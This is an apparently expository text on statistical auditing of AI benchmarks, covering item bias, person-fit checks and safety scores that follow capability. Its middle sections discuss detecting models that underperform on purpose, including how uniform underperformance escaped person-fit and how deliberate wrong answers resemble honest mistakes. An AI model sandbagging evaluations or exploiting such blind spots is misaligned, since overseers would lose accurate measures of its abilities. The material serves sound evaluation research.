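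Accounting for clustering can greatly increase a p-value. Paquin and Jain tested whether nine text features affected difficulty in the same way in both halves of MMLU. The p-value was about 10⁻²⁵ when the items were treated as independent, 0.0009 after allowing for clustering by the 57 subjects, and 0.06 with a resampling method designed for small numbers of clusters.

Relatedness also affects cutoffs from simulated data. In their simulations without DIF, Stewart and colleagues generated each model's answers from its own ability, without adding any resemblance between related models. Real related models share quirks, so the cutoffs are probably too low, and some of the 13 items that exceeded the strict cutoff may still be false alarms. An auditor can fix this by giving each simulated model family its own random shift on each item and estimating the size of the shifts from the neutral items.

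Before anyone sees the results, a written plan should specify the groups of models, the anchors, how refusals are scored, the main test and the checks that the finding has to pass. Zheng and Yang set such criteria for nine variations of their analysis, including leaving out each of five model families and limiting how many models one owner could contribute. At least three of the five benchmarks had to show a significant excess in every variation, and they did.

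### What a null result means

An audit may find no significant bias because it tested too few models. If the 60 models in each group were independent, a test of the virology item would detect a true penalty of 1 logit about 66 percent of the time. That would fall to about 25 percent if the models came in families of six with a correlation of 0.5 within each family. To reach 80 percent with models related in this way, the auditor would need about 290 per group, from 48 families.

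Testing the items together helps but doesn't remove the problem. In the earlier example, 40 sensitive items each had a penalty of 0.4 logits, and the average penalty had a standard error of 0.15. If relatedness among the models increases the standard error by the same factor as before, to 0.28, the chance of detecting the penalty falls from 78 percent to about 31 percent.

The auditor should report a confidence interval as well as a verdict. An estimated penalty of 0.3 logits with a standard error of 0.79 has a 95 percent interval from about −1.2 to 1.8, which is compatible with both no bias and severe suppression. To conclude that bias is negligible, the auditor must decide in advance what size of penalty would matter, say 0.5 logits, and show that the whole interval lies below it.

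Low power also inflates the estimates for flagged items. With a standard error of 0.79, an estimate has to reach about 1.5 logits to be significant, so an item with a true penalty of 1 logit is flagged only when its estimate is at least 50% too large. Subtracting the estimates for flagged items from a model's score would therefore overcorrect it.

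## Checking a single model

The tests described so far compare groups of models, but an auditor often has to judge one new release. A single model adds only one row to the response matrix, far too little to show whether a particular item is biased. The auditor can still fit each item's difficulty and discrimination on reference models, hold those values fixed, and check whether the new model's answers are consistent with them. One check estimates the model's ability once from neutral items and once from sensitive items, then compares the two estimates. The other, person-fit, measures how improbable the model's whole pattern of answers is given its estimated ability.

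Both checks depend on the reference models. If the pool includes many heavily safeguarded models, their refusals will already have raised the estimated difficulty of the sensitive items, and the new model's refusals will look normal. With a suitable pool, fixed item parameters can carry over to new models fairly well. In *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025) fitted the parameters of medical exam questions on 57 models, then estimated the abilities of 14 other models from 80 percent of the questions and correctly predicted 83.3 percent of the answers to the rest. But a new model much stronger than every reference model may pass nearly all the items, which leaves its ability poorly determined. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* advises recalibrating the items for future models.

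### Comparing two ability estimates

Suppose a new model's estimated ability is 1.2 on the neutral items, with a standard error of 0.25, and 0.4 on the sensitive items, with a standard error of 0.35. The difference is 0.8 logits. Because the two sets share no items, the auditor can combine the standard errors as if they were independent:

z = (1.2 − 0.4) / √(0.25² + 0.35²) = 0.8 / 0.43 = 1.86

If the two abilities were equal, chance would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, about 6 percent of the time. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from −0.04 to 1.64 logits, so the data are compatible with anything from no suppression to a severe loss.

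Exam providers use the same comparison to catch cheating. Sinharay and Jensen (2018), in *Higher-Order Asymptotics and Its Application to Testing the Equality of the Examinee Ability*, mention using it to find people who saw some of the questions in advance, since they do suspiciously well on those questions. A safeguarded model shows the opposite pattern, doing suspiciously badly on the sensitive questions. In their three simulations, two more refined tests performed somewhat better than the standard methods, which include the z test above.

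The comparison is also called differential person functioning, the counterpart of DIF for a single test-taker. Winsteps' *Table 31.1 Differential person functioning DPF pairwise*, a manual page for a statistics program, likewise describes dividing the difference by its joint standard error. For DIF, Winsteps' *DIF* gives the rule of thumb that a difference should exceed 0.5 logits and be at least about twice its standard error. By that rule, the difference in the example is large enough to matter but falls just short of significance. The same manual page suggests increasing the standard error by 12 percent to allow for imprecise item difficulties, which would lower z to 1.66.

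Precision here depends more on the number of items than on the number of models. An item with a discrimination of 1 is most informative when the model has a 50 percent chance of passing it. Even if every item were that well matched, an auditor would need 64 neutral items for a standard error of 0.25 and 33 sensitive items for a standard error of 0.35. An auditor who wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 0.8 logits needs about 100 items of each kind.

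As with the group tests, the comparison is worth running twice, once with refusals counted as wrong and once with them left blank. If the model refuses every sensitive item, neither version works, because the first would put its ability on those items at minus infinity and the second would have no answers to use.

A specialist weakness would produce the same result as a safeguard. A model that saw few virology papers in training could also score 1.2 on the neutral items and 0.4 on virology, and such uneven profiles are common. Luo and colleagues estimated the abilities of 71 models in 11 medical topics, each on a scale with a standard deviation of 1. Kimi K2 scored 2.04 in communication skills but 0.58 in respiratory and renal medicine. GPT-5, the best model overall, scored 2.95 in cardiology and 1.05 in communication skills. (The communication estimates rest on only 31 questions.)

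The auditor should therefore calculate the same difference for every reference model. Suppose their true differences average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.6 logits. Including the measurement error of 0.43 raises the expected standard deviation to √(0.6² + 0.43²), or 0.74. The new model's difference of 0.8 is then only 1.1 standard deviations from the average, which would be unremarkable even for a model without safeguards.

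### How person-fit works

The two-ability comparison requires the auditor to decide in advance which items are sensitive. Person-fit doesn't, so it might also catch a filter that reacts to something unexpected, such as formal notation. The most common measure is l_z. It starts from the log-likelihood of the model's answers:

l = Σ [x ln P + (1 − x) ln(1 − P)]

l_z = (l − expected l) / standard deviation of l

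Here x is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and P is the chance of answering the item correctly at the model's estimated ability. A strongly negative l_z means the answers are improbable for a model of that ability.

Suppose two models take the same eight items, all with a discrimination of 1. Four are easy, with a difficulty of −2, and four are hard, with a difficulty of 2. Each model passes four items, so both have an estimated ability of 0.

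| | Chance of passing | Model D passes | Model E passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 easy sensitive items | 88% | 2 | 0 |
| 2 easy neutral items | 88% | 2 | 2 |
| 4 hard neutral items | 12% | 0 | 2 |
| Log-likelihood | | −1.02 | −9.02 |
| l_z | | 1.0 | −3.3 |

An expected result, such as passing an easy item, lowers the log-likelihood by 0.127, and a surprising one lowers it by 2.127. All of model D's results are expected. Model E has four surprises, because it fails both easy sensitive items and passes two hard neutral ones. For a model with an ability of 0, the log-likelihood averages −2.92 with a standard deviation of 1.83, so model E's log-likelihood is 3.3 standard deviations below the average, even though its total score is not unusual.

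If l_z followed a standard normal distribution, a value of −3.3 would occur by chance about once in 2,000 tests. Counting the possible answer patterns directly puts the chance at about once in 100 tests. *Asymptotically Correct Person Fit z-Statistics For the Rasch Testlet Model* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work that found the same tendency toward extreme negative values, especially on short tests.

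On longer tests, l_z tends to flag too few test-takers. As Sinharay (2026), in *Simplicity Above Elegance*, explains, the analyst estimates ability from the same answers that l_z then judges, which makes them look more consistent than they are. A corrected version, l_z*, allows for this by reducing the variance:

Corrected variance = Σ w²P(1 − P) − (Σ P′w)² / I

w is ln(P/(1 − P)), P′ is the slope of the item's curve at the estimated ability, and I is the total information the items give about ability. Suppose a test has 60 items that are 2 logits too easy for the model and 20 that are 2 logits too hard, all with a discrimination of 1. The correction lowers the variance from 33.6 to 25.2, and an l_z of −1.50 becomes −1.73. Only the corrected value passes the one-sided 5 percent cutoff of −1.645.

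An item that the model has a 50 percent chance of passing contributes nothing to l_z, because success and failure are equally unsurprising. Such items are the best for estimating ability, so a test built for the two-ability comparison may be poor at detecting misfit. Detecting misfit requires sensitive items that the model should find easy. Even then, an ordinary l_z doesn't show that the model answered normally. *Reducing Calibration Bias for Person Fit Assessment by Mixture Model Expansion* explains that l_z is best at detecting random answering and worse at detecting other patterns, such as giving the same answer throughout.

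A weakness in one subject area can also make l_z negative, because the statistic assumes that the test measures a single ability, as Lin and colleagues point out. In the medical study, misfit appeared at every level of ability and was more common among weak models. Strong models also failed easy questions without any apparent safety cause. OpenAI's codex-mini, which ranked third, correctly answered 88.5 percent of the easiest questions but 98.1 percent of those in the next tier.

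### A test of person-fit on AI models

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, published in August 2026, provides the best evidence on how person-fit performs with AI models. The researchers collected answers from up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items, of which 5,067 were usable. Five benchmarks reward refusing harmful requests: AdvBench, HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, Do-Not-Answer and AHB. OR-Bench-Hard rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, Health-ORSC covers harm in health contexts, and TruthfulQA tests truthfulness.

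With so few models per item, the fitted parameters were unstable until the researchers added priors on discrimination and the item intercept. To measure the improvement, they split the models into random halves, fitted each half separately, and took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half. Without priors, these items kept only 28 percent of that discrimination in the second half on AdvBench and 38 percent on HarmBench. With priors, they kept 68 and 76 percent. When checking a single model, overestimated discrimination makes ordinary mistakes seem less likely than they are.

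The researchers then estimated each model's ability on each benchmark and looked for common factors among the 134 models with complete data. One factor explained 47 percent of the variation and two explained 69 percent. The three factors mentioned earlier, which explained 77 percent, group the benchmarks as follows:

- **Refusal strictness** combines HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, with OR-Bench-Hard at the opposite end. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench had a correlation of 0.89 with each other and about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard.
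- **Truthfulness** combines TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer, and is almost unrelated to refusal strictness.
- **Contextual harm** combines AdvBench and Health-ORSC, and has a correlation of 0.65 with refusal strictness.

Some statistical criteria favored two factors over three, so the researchers consider only the existence of at least two firmly established. Two factors are enough to make a single l_z across all eight benchmarks misleading, because a strict but untruthful model would look inconsistent.

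They tested person-fit on 196 HarmBench items alone. Using prompts, they made models change their behavior either on every item or selectively, on one category of items or only on items with a particular marker. They flagged any run with an l_z of −0.87 or lower, a cutoff that 10 percent of 171 unaltered models also met. (A standard normal distribution would put the cutoff at −1.28, which shows why it's safer to set it from real models.)

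| Where behavior changed | Runs flagged by person-fit |
|---|---|
| One category of items | 28 of 31 (90%) |
| Marked items only | 29 of 30 (97%) |
| Every item | 11 of 31 (35%) |

Selective changes were detected in at least 80 percent of runs for every type of prompt, though each rate is based on only 10 or 11 runs. Uniform changes mostly went undetected because the answers remained consistent with each other and looked like those of a model with a different level of ability. The two-ability comparison also misses uniform changes, since a model that underperforms equally on neutral and sensitive items shows no difference between them.

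A false-positive rate of 10 percent is high for routine screening. If 5 of 100 new releases underperformed selectively and person-fit caught 90 percent of them, it would correctly flag four or five models and wrongly flag nine or ten, so about two-thirds of the flags would be false alarms.

To catch uniform changes, the researchers compared a model's ability on 40 items with an earlier estimate. This caught 84 percent of the uniform runs, and combining it with person-fit caught 94 to 97 percent of runs of every kind. But a new release usually has no earlier estimate. A third check compares individual answers with stored ones, and it correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models behind 16 API endpoints. One endpoint's results changed on 33.6 percent of TruthfulQA items in two months, compared with about 2 percent expected from random variation. An auditor could use this check to notice a new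 filter or fallback.

These detection rates may not carry over to capability tests. On HarmBench, a refusal counts as a pass, so "ability" there means a tendency to refuse, and the altered runs scored higher than the normal ones. On a capability test, underperformance lowers the score, and the model may answer wrongly instead of refusing. Luo and colleagues applied person-fit to a capability test, but they had no runs in which they knew a model was holding back. The researchers who ran the HarmBench test also expect models trained to underperform to be harder to catch than models following a prompt.

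### Why neither check reveals a motive

Model E could have failed the two easy sensitive items for at least four reasons: a filter blocked them, the model refused because of its safety training, it lacked the knowledge, or it deliberately answered wrongly. With refusals counted as wrong, all four produce the same row of the response matrix and therefore the same l_z. The two-ability comparison uses the same right and wrong answers, so it can't distinguish the causes either.

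Human testing has the same limitation. Lin and colleagues list cheating, low motivation and random answering as possible causes of misfit, and *Using Person Fit Statistics to Detect Outliers in Survey Research* adds that some people approach the questions differently. The matrix alone can't show the cause, so an auditor also has to use the response logs, reworded questions and changes to the safeguards described earlier.

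Blocks and refusals often show up in logs, but a deliberate wrong answer can look just like an honest mistake. Multiple-choice scores can sometimes help tell the two apart. A model that knows nothing about 33 four-option questions should get about eight right by guessing, and would get two or fewer only about 0.5 percent of the time. A score that low suggests the model recognized the right answers and avoided them, although misleading options or errors in the answer key could also explain it.

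## When ability distorts safety scores

A model's ability can also distort its safety score. Suppose a benchmark asks for exploit code, and a judge counts a response as harmful only if the code works. A weak model agrees to 60 percent of the requests, but only 20 percent of its code works, so 12 percent of its responses are harmful. A strong model agrees to 25 percent, and 90 percent of its code works, so 22.5 percent are harmful. The weak model therefore looks safer, even though it agrees to more than twice as many requests.

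Ability can also raise a safety score. BBQ, a test of social bias, consists of questions about short scenes involving people from different social groups. Ambiguous scenes give too little information to answer the question, so the right response is that nobody can tell, while disambiguated scenes contain the answer. A model with good reading comprehension will get the disambiguated questions right whatever stereotypes it has absorbed, so it can look fair because it understands the question.

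### Safetywashing

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how common such effects were in *Safetywashing*. The title is their term for presenting capability gains as safety gains. They applied principal component analysis to the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks to find the weighted combination on which the models differed most. This capability score captured 70.8 percent of the variation. They then calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark, scored so that higher always meant safer.

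| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, disambiguated | Social bias | 0.77 |
| BBQ, ambiguous | Social bias | −0.37 |
| Three kinds of jailbreak attack | Resisting prompts designed to defeat safeguards | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Power-seeking and harm in text games | −0.50 |
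| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's views | −0.67 |
| WMDP (three subjects) | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −0.81 to −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA scores tracked capability about as closely as scores on another capability benchmark would. Ren and colleagues counted correlations below 0.40 as low and concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. They suggest that scores on tests of moral knowledge rise with capability while scores on tests of behavior may not, but they advise measuring the correlation rather than relying on that distinction.

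Their threshold is meant to catch misleading publicity, so it doesn't flag strong negative correlations. A developer can't use WMDP to advertise a bigger model as safer, because bigger models score worse on it. But a correlation with ability of −0.88 is as strong as one of 0.88, so someone who reads the WMDP score as a measure of a model's willingness to help with weapons will be misled.

Sometimes a safety score depends on ability only because of its scoring formula. Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, adds the squared calibration error to a second term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between the Brier score and accuracy on MMLU, but only 0.20 for a measure based on the calibration error alone. Dropping the second term removed most of the influence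 of ability, even though the questions stayed the same.

These correlations depend on which models are included. A developer's newer models tend to be stronger and may also have had more safety training, so capability and safety can rise together even if neither affects the other. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for AI agents, the correlation between capability and misalignment was −0.45 for the original 21 models, 0.07 for 19 new ones and −0.16 for all 40. Within the six organizations that had at least four models each, the correlations varied in sign and averaged close to zero.

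*PropensityBench* (2025), a later test of how readily AI agents take unsafe actions, also found little relation between that tendency and a model's rating on LMArena, where users vote for the better of two answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the highest ratings and one of the strongest unsafe tendencies. Claude 4 Sonnet was also highly rated but much safer. However, LMArena ratings are an imperfect measure of ability. In Ren and colleagues' data, an earlier version of the ratings correlated only 0.62 with the capability score, and an imprecise measure makes any real link look weaker.

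*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) compares newer models on scenarios about human rights in daily life. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.61 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash on capability and 0.11 points higher on safety. Comparing models within a family removes many of the differences between developers, but two or three comparisons can't establish a general rule.

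### Separating safety from reasoning

A benchmark's correlation with capability doesn't show what else the benchmark measures. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the nonprofit AI research institute Ai2, addresses this by estimating several abilities at once from models' answers to individual questions. It uses results from 100 open-weight models on 16 benchmarks with more than 34,000 questions. Six benchmarks test general reasoning, and the other ten come from the safety suite for Ai2's Olmo 3 models.

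BenchMIRT uses the same kind of item response model as the HarmBench audit described earlier. Although Ai2 didn't specify what each benchmark was supposed to measure, BenchMIRT recovered two main dimensions, which Ai2 identified as safety and general reasoning. The same two emerged whenever Ai2 repeated the analysis from scratch.

| Benchmark | Correlation with general reasoning | Correlation with safety dimension |
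|---|---|---|
| Six reasoning benchmarks | 0.67 to 0.97 | −0.41 to 0.00 |
| JailbreakTrigger | 0.27 | −0.91 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.14 | −0.90 |
| HarmBench | 0.32 | −0.90 |
| Do-Anything-Now | 0.20 | −0.88 |
| WildGuardTest | 0.40 | −0.87 |
| StrongReject | −0.16 | −0.84 |
| XSTest | 0.46 | −0.53 |
| ToxiGen | 0.40 | −0.32 |
| BBQ | 0.85 | −0.06 |
| WMDP | −0.89 | 0.21 |

The minus signs in the last column seem to arise because the safety dimension runs backwards, with higher values meaning less safe. Ai2 reports that strong performance on the jailbreak benchmarks was associated with safety, yet their correlations with this dimension are close to −0.9. The reversal is harmless because the direction of an estimated dimension is arbitrary, but only the size of these correlations shows how closely a benchmark follows safety.

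BBQ scores have a correlation of 0.85 with reasoning, so reasoning ability accounts for about 72 percent of the variation in them (0.85²). Ai2 cites a BBQ question about a grandson and grandfather trying to book an Uber, which tests age bias but also requires the model to keep track of the two people. A low score may therefore reflect poor reading more than prejudice.

Most of the ten safety benchmarks test whether a model resists harmful requests, so the safety dimension largely measures a tendency to refuse. A model could be free of social bias and still answer requests for malware. BBQ might therefore measure some fairness despite its near-zero correlation with this dimension, though its close link with reasoning limits how much.

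BBQ also affects broader safety scores. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024) uses it to cover social discrimination and averages its normalized score with those of four other benchmarks. If better reading comprehension raises a model's BBQ score by 20 points, its overall safety score rises by 4 points without any change in its behavior. Ren and colleagues also criticize Google DeepMind for presenting results from the disambiguated version as a safety metric, since BBQ included that version only as a point of comparison.

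A model scores well on WMDP if it refuses to provide hazardous knowledge or doesn't have it. Scores correlate at −0.89 with reasoning, which suggests that they mostly reflect differences in knowledge. That is acceptable in a test of knowledge, and a developer who has tried to remove hazardous knowledge from a model can use WMDP to check the result. But ranking different models by their WMDP scores mostly places the less capable ones higher.

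XSTest combines harmless questions that sound dangerous with harmful ones that resemble them. Its scores partly follow both safety and reasoning, which Ai2 attributes to the mix of questions. In WildJailbreak, too, scores on the harmless prompts followed reasoning more than safety, but these prompts are only 250 of 2,250 items and hardly affect the total. HarmBench scores followed safety overall, except on the copyright items discussed earlier. ToxiGen scores followed neither dimension closely, partly because the models averaged 92 percent and so differed little.

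In Ai2's tests, BenchMIRT correctly predicted 79 percent of answers it had not seen, compared with 70 percent for a method that assumes a model does about as well on each question as on the whole benchmark. But the plain average was slightly better for ranking models on randomly chosen held-out questions.

All 100 models date from March 2025 or earlier, so the correlations may not hold for current ones. The dimensions also depend on which benchmarks were chosen, and a suite with more tests of bias or honesty might have produced a third dimension. Even the sign of a correlation can change between studies. HarmBench scores rose slightly with reasoning in Ai2's data, while resistance to jailbreaks built on HarmBench requests fell with capability in Ren and colleagues' data. The two studies used different models and prompts.

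### Reversing the DIF analysis

A correlation describes a whole benchmark. To find the individual safety items that ability distorts, an auditor can reverse the differential item functioning (DIF) design, so that the groups differ in ability and the matching score measures safety:

1. Estimate each model's ability from neutral capability items, and divide the models into a weaker and a stronger group.
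2. Estimate each model's safety from anchor items that ability should hardly affect. Direct requests for harmful text that any of the models could write are good candidates, with only refusals counted as safe.
3. Match weaker and stronger models on that estimate.
4. Test whether the matched models still differ on each of the other safety items.

The table shows possible results for models that refuse 60 percent of the harmful requests they recognize. The results assume that weaker models produce working code in 30 percent of attempts and stronger ones in 90 percent, and that weaker models notice a hidden hazard 50 percent of the time and stronger ones 95 percent.

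| Safety item | Weaker models safe | Stronger models safe | Weaker minus stronger (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request for a threatening letter | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Exploit code, harmful only if it works | 88% | 64% | 1.42 |
| Hazard hidden in a data file | 30% | 57% | −1.13 |
| Average | 59% | 60% | |

The average scores are almost the same, although ability strongly affects two of the three items. Higher scores for weaker models suggest that an item counts inability as safety, while higher scores for stronger models suggest that it rewards recognizing harm.

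The auditor can check the first explanation by rescoring the same responses with only refusals counted as safe. In the example, both groups would then score 60 percent on the exploit item and the gap would vanish. The usual scoring methods already differ in whether they count a failed attempt as safe. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* scored AdvBench by string matching and HarmBench with an AI judge. A search for refusal phrases would not count a failed attempt as safe, but a judge that assesses the harm in the answer may.

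The data for such an analysis already exist in Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* and *XSTest* pages, which provide item-level responses from the same 81 models on 400 and 450 items, respectively. Splitting these models by ability would give about 40 in each group, far more than the 11 Anthropic models in the developer comparison by Stewart and colleagues. The formula given earlier gives a standard error of about 0.45 logits for an item of medium difficulty, so a gap of roughly 0.9 logits would be significant, though related models would raise that threshold.

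Matching on safety also has problems. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) points to strong ceiling effects and the variety of harms that safety benchmarks cover. One of the 81 models gave the same result on every HarmBench item, so its safety has no finite estimate. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, 11 of the 22 models tested for jailbreaks refused every request. Averaging over three published jailbreak templates brought all of them below the ceiling. However, if weak models can't follow a template, they would again look safe because they lack ability.

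No single safety score is enough for matching models, because harms vary. In the factor analysis described earlier, how strictly a model refuses was nearly unrelated to how truthful it is, so an auditor should match models on refusals when testing refusal items and on truthfulness when testing truthfulness items.

An item may also be flagged because of safety training rather than ability. If stronger models are newer, and their developers have trained them to refuse requests about election fraud, these models will do better on those items than their general safety predicts. The auditor can reduce this problem by comparing large and small models from the same family, which are more likely to have had similar safety training.

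### Checking whether a weak model refused

When a single weak model gets a good safety score, an auditor can look at how it responded to the harmful requests. *LJ-Bench* (Tseng, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a small example. The benchmark has 630 questions about 76 types of crime, based on California law and the Model Penal Code, a template for US criminal statutes. Gemini 1.5 Pro rated each response for harm from 1 to 5.

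Tseng and colleagues tested 16 models against up to ten jailbreak methods. Gemma-2B, the smallest of the eight open models they compared, had consistently low harm scores and resisted the attacks better than much larger models. Since a model that small might be unable to write a useful criminal plan, they checked how often it refused. It refused between 62.9 and 92.4 percent of the time, depending on the attack. When an attack succeeded, Gemma-2B gave structured, step-by-step answers about as specific as those of larger models. They concluded that its low scores mainly reflected safety training.

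The second finding is more persuasive because it shows that Gemma-2B could write detailed answers to at least some of the questions. The refusal rate is less informative than it sounds, because the researchers counted every response with a harm score of 1 as a refusal, and the judge could also have given a 1 to a confused or off-topic answer. The researchers also used several other AI judges, but this doesn't settle the matter if those judges also rate harm rather than refusal. The answers that weren't counted as refusals may also have been to the easier questions.

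As a stronger check, the auditor could have people label a sample of the low-scoring responses as refusals, failed attempts or irrelevant text. The auditor could also give Gemma-2B harmless planning tasks of similar complexity. If it handled those about as well as the larger models but wrote few harmful plans, lack of ability would be an unlikely explanation for its low scores.

### Pairing harmful with harmless requests

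Some benchmarks include a check of this kind in the score. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces the company's Safety Index, which combines five evaluations and tests models on harmful and harmless requests about the same types of harm. The score is a weighted mean of the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless ones answered, with the refusal share counting for more. A model that refused everything would get no credit for the harmless requests.

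One of the five evaluations is based on *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues at Scale AI, 2025), which has 500 adversarial prompts about national security and public safety, each with a benign counterpart. Another is based on OR-Bench, which has a set of toxic prompts and a set of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects.

Pairing harmful requests with harmless ones exposes a model that seems safe only because it refuses too much. Whether it also exposes a weak model depends on what counts as answering a harmless request. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* describes a version of the benchmark in which a program looks for refusal phrases, so even a useless answer earns credit on a harmless prompt and is marked unsafe on a toxic one. This scoring measures willingness to answer, and a weak model gains no advantage from its incapacity. If a judge instead rated how harmful or helpful each answer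 was, a weak model would gain on the harmful requests and lose on the harmless ones, and its total score would depend on how the two were weighted.

*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes a move toward treating helpfulness as part of a safe answer. Some evaluations now expect a refusal to explain why the model can't fulfill the request, for instance. That may be better for users, but it gives an advantage to models that write good explanations.

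Pairing harmful requests with harmless ones doesn't remove the need to recognize harm. Suppose two models both refuse whatever they judge harmful and answer everything else. One classifies 95 percent of requests correctly and the other 75 percent, each with the same accuracy on harmful and harmless requests. They will score 95 and 75 however the two kinds of request are weighted, although they are equally disposed to behave safely. BenchMIRT's results for XSTest and WildJailbreak, in which harmless prompts leaned toward reasoning, fit this explanation.

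To separate a model's ability to recognize harmful requests from its tendency to refuse them, an auditor can ask the model in a separate session whether each request is harmful, then calculate how often it refuses the ones it labelled harmful. In the example, both models would refuse all of them. This method is imperfect because a model may detect a danger when asked to look for it but miss it during a task.

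The Safety Index has another limit when comparing proprietary models with open-weight ones. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own interfaces, which may include filters, and runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. This reflects what someone trying to misuse each model would face, but a gap between the two groups may come from the filters rather than the models. Pairing requests does not separate these two causes.

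Artificial Analysis has so far left bias, manipulation and ideological preference out of its index because the right response to them is a matter of judgment. This excludes tests like BBQ. The company also plots the index and the refusal rate against its measure of intelligence, much as Ren and colleagues recommended, so readers can see how closely safety scores follow ability among the models tested.

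## Correcting and reporting the scores

An auditor who finds that safeguards make some items harder can calculate the effect on the total score by multiplying the share of sensitive items by the average drop in the pass rate on them. Suppose 10 of a benchmark's 100 items are sensitive. A model passes 80 percent of the neutral items and, without safeguards, would pass 70 percent of the sensitive ones, for a total of 79 percent. If safeguards lower its pass rate on the sensitive items by 25 percentage points, to 45 percent, its total falls by 0.1 × 25 = 2.5 points, to 76.5 percent.

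A loss of 2.5 points can change the ranking of models with similar scores, though it won't make a strong model look weak. A model without safeguards that scores 78 would now rank above this one. Leading models can be even closer than that, as the top three on the Vals Index were in November 2026.

Real losses can be larger, as in the 5.1-point gap between Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in a footnote to its results, attributes the gap to cyber safeguards, even though the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity. On a set of 66 tasks, 5.1 points amounts to between three and four tasks.

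### From logits to points

A DIF analysis usually gives the penalty in logits, and the number of points a model loses as a result depends on its ability. The table shows how much ten affected items would lower the total score on the 100-item benchmark, assuming a discrimination of 1.

| Effect on each of the ten items | Model with a 50% chance of passing | Model with a 95% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
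| 1 logit harder | 2.3 points | 0.8 points |
| Model refuses 40% of the time | 2.0 points | 3.8 points |

The auditor should calculate the score loss separately for each model, because adding the same number of points to every safeguarded model would overcorrect some and undercorrect others.

It's also better to correct the total using the average penalty on all the sensitive items than to add up the inflated estimates for the flagged ones. The uncertainty in that average carries over to the total. If the average penalty is 25 points with a standard error of 6, its 95 percent interval runs from about 13 to 37 points, so the total is about 1.3 to 3.7 points too low.

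### How the choice of items reorders close models

The best evidence on how DIF affects rankings comes from the September 2026 study by Zheng and Yang, which compared five families of open models: Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral/Mixtral and Phi. For each benchmark, they had answers from between 1,823 and 5,000 models, many of them modified versions that outside developers had uploaded. They split the uploaders into two halves, used one half's models to find the items with the least DIF between families, and scored the other half's models on those items. They then swapped the halves, so that no model's own answers helped choose the items it was scored on.

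The table shows how many close pairs (models within one percentage point of each other) from different families changed order on the low-DIF items and on 1,000 matched random subsets. The last column repeats the comparison with random subsets for close pairs from the same family.

| Benchmark | Close pairs | Reversed on low-DIF items | Reversed on random items (median) | Excess in points | Excess for same-family pairs |
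|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% | 28.6 | 10.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% | 16.9 | 10.2 |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% | 24.4 | 10.3 |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% | 19.5 | 10.2 |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% | −0.9 | −0.8 |

On MMLU-Pro, a lead of up to one point predicted which model would lead on the low-DIF items little better than chance. Larger leads were much more reliable. Only 2.5 to 4.2 percent of all pairs of models from different families changed order, but that includes pairs whose scores were far apart.

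DIF between families can't explain the whole excess. Two models from the same family share any advantage their family has on an item, yet these pairs changed order about 10 points more often on low-DIF subsets than on random ones. So selecting low-DIF items must have changed the test in some other way too. The additional effect for pairs from different families was 6.7 to 18.0 points on the four affected benchmarks. The total excess also depended on how the researchers adjusted for ability. A second method gave 7.5 to 23.1 points on the same benchmarks.

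No family gained consistently from the low-DIF items. To see whether the high-DIF items had something in common, Zheng and Yang took 50 from each benchmark and paired each with a low-DIF item of the same subject and similar difficulty. Two AI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, then labelled all 500 items for ten features, such as factual knowledge, negation and code, without being shown which items had high DIF. None of the features reliably distinguished high-DIF items from low-DIF ones. The largest difference, for spatial and temporal reasoning, was 9.6 percentage points in one model's labels, but it was not significant, and the difference was only 0.8 points in the other's labels.

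This is weak evidence about safety content, in either direction. None of the ten features covered sensitive subjects, and the groups were model families rather than levels of safeguards. The design would also have missed a penalty on a whole subject, such as virology in MMLU. The audit compared virology questions only with each other, and the low-DIF version of the test kept virology's weight the same. If safeguards had made every virology question harder for one family by the same amount, the penalty would have stayed in the score. The adjustment for ability, which used up to 128 dimensions, could also have treated a general tendency to refuse as another ability. The study does show that the choice of items can decide a close ranking, so an effect of safeguards on a few items could do the same.

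### Four ways to correct a score

The auditor can delete the affected items, give them separate parameters for each group, report them separately, or test the model again without safeguards. The table shows each remedy applied to the model from the start of this section, which passes 45 percent of the sensitive items instead of 70 because of its safeguards. It also shows a second model with the same neutral score that passes 45 percent of the sensitive items because it knows less virology.

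| Score after each remedy | Safeguards cause the loss | Weaker knowledge causes the loss |
|---|---|---|
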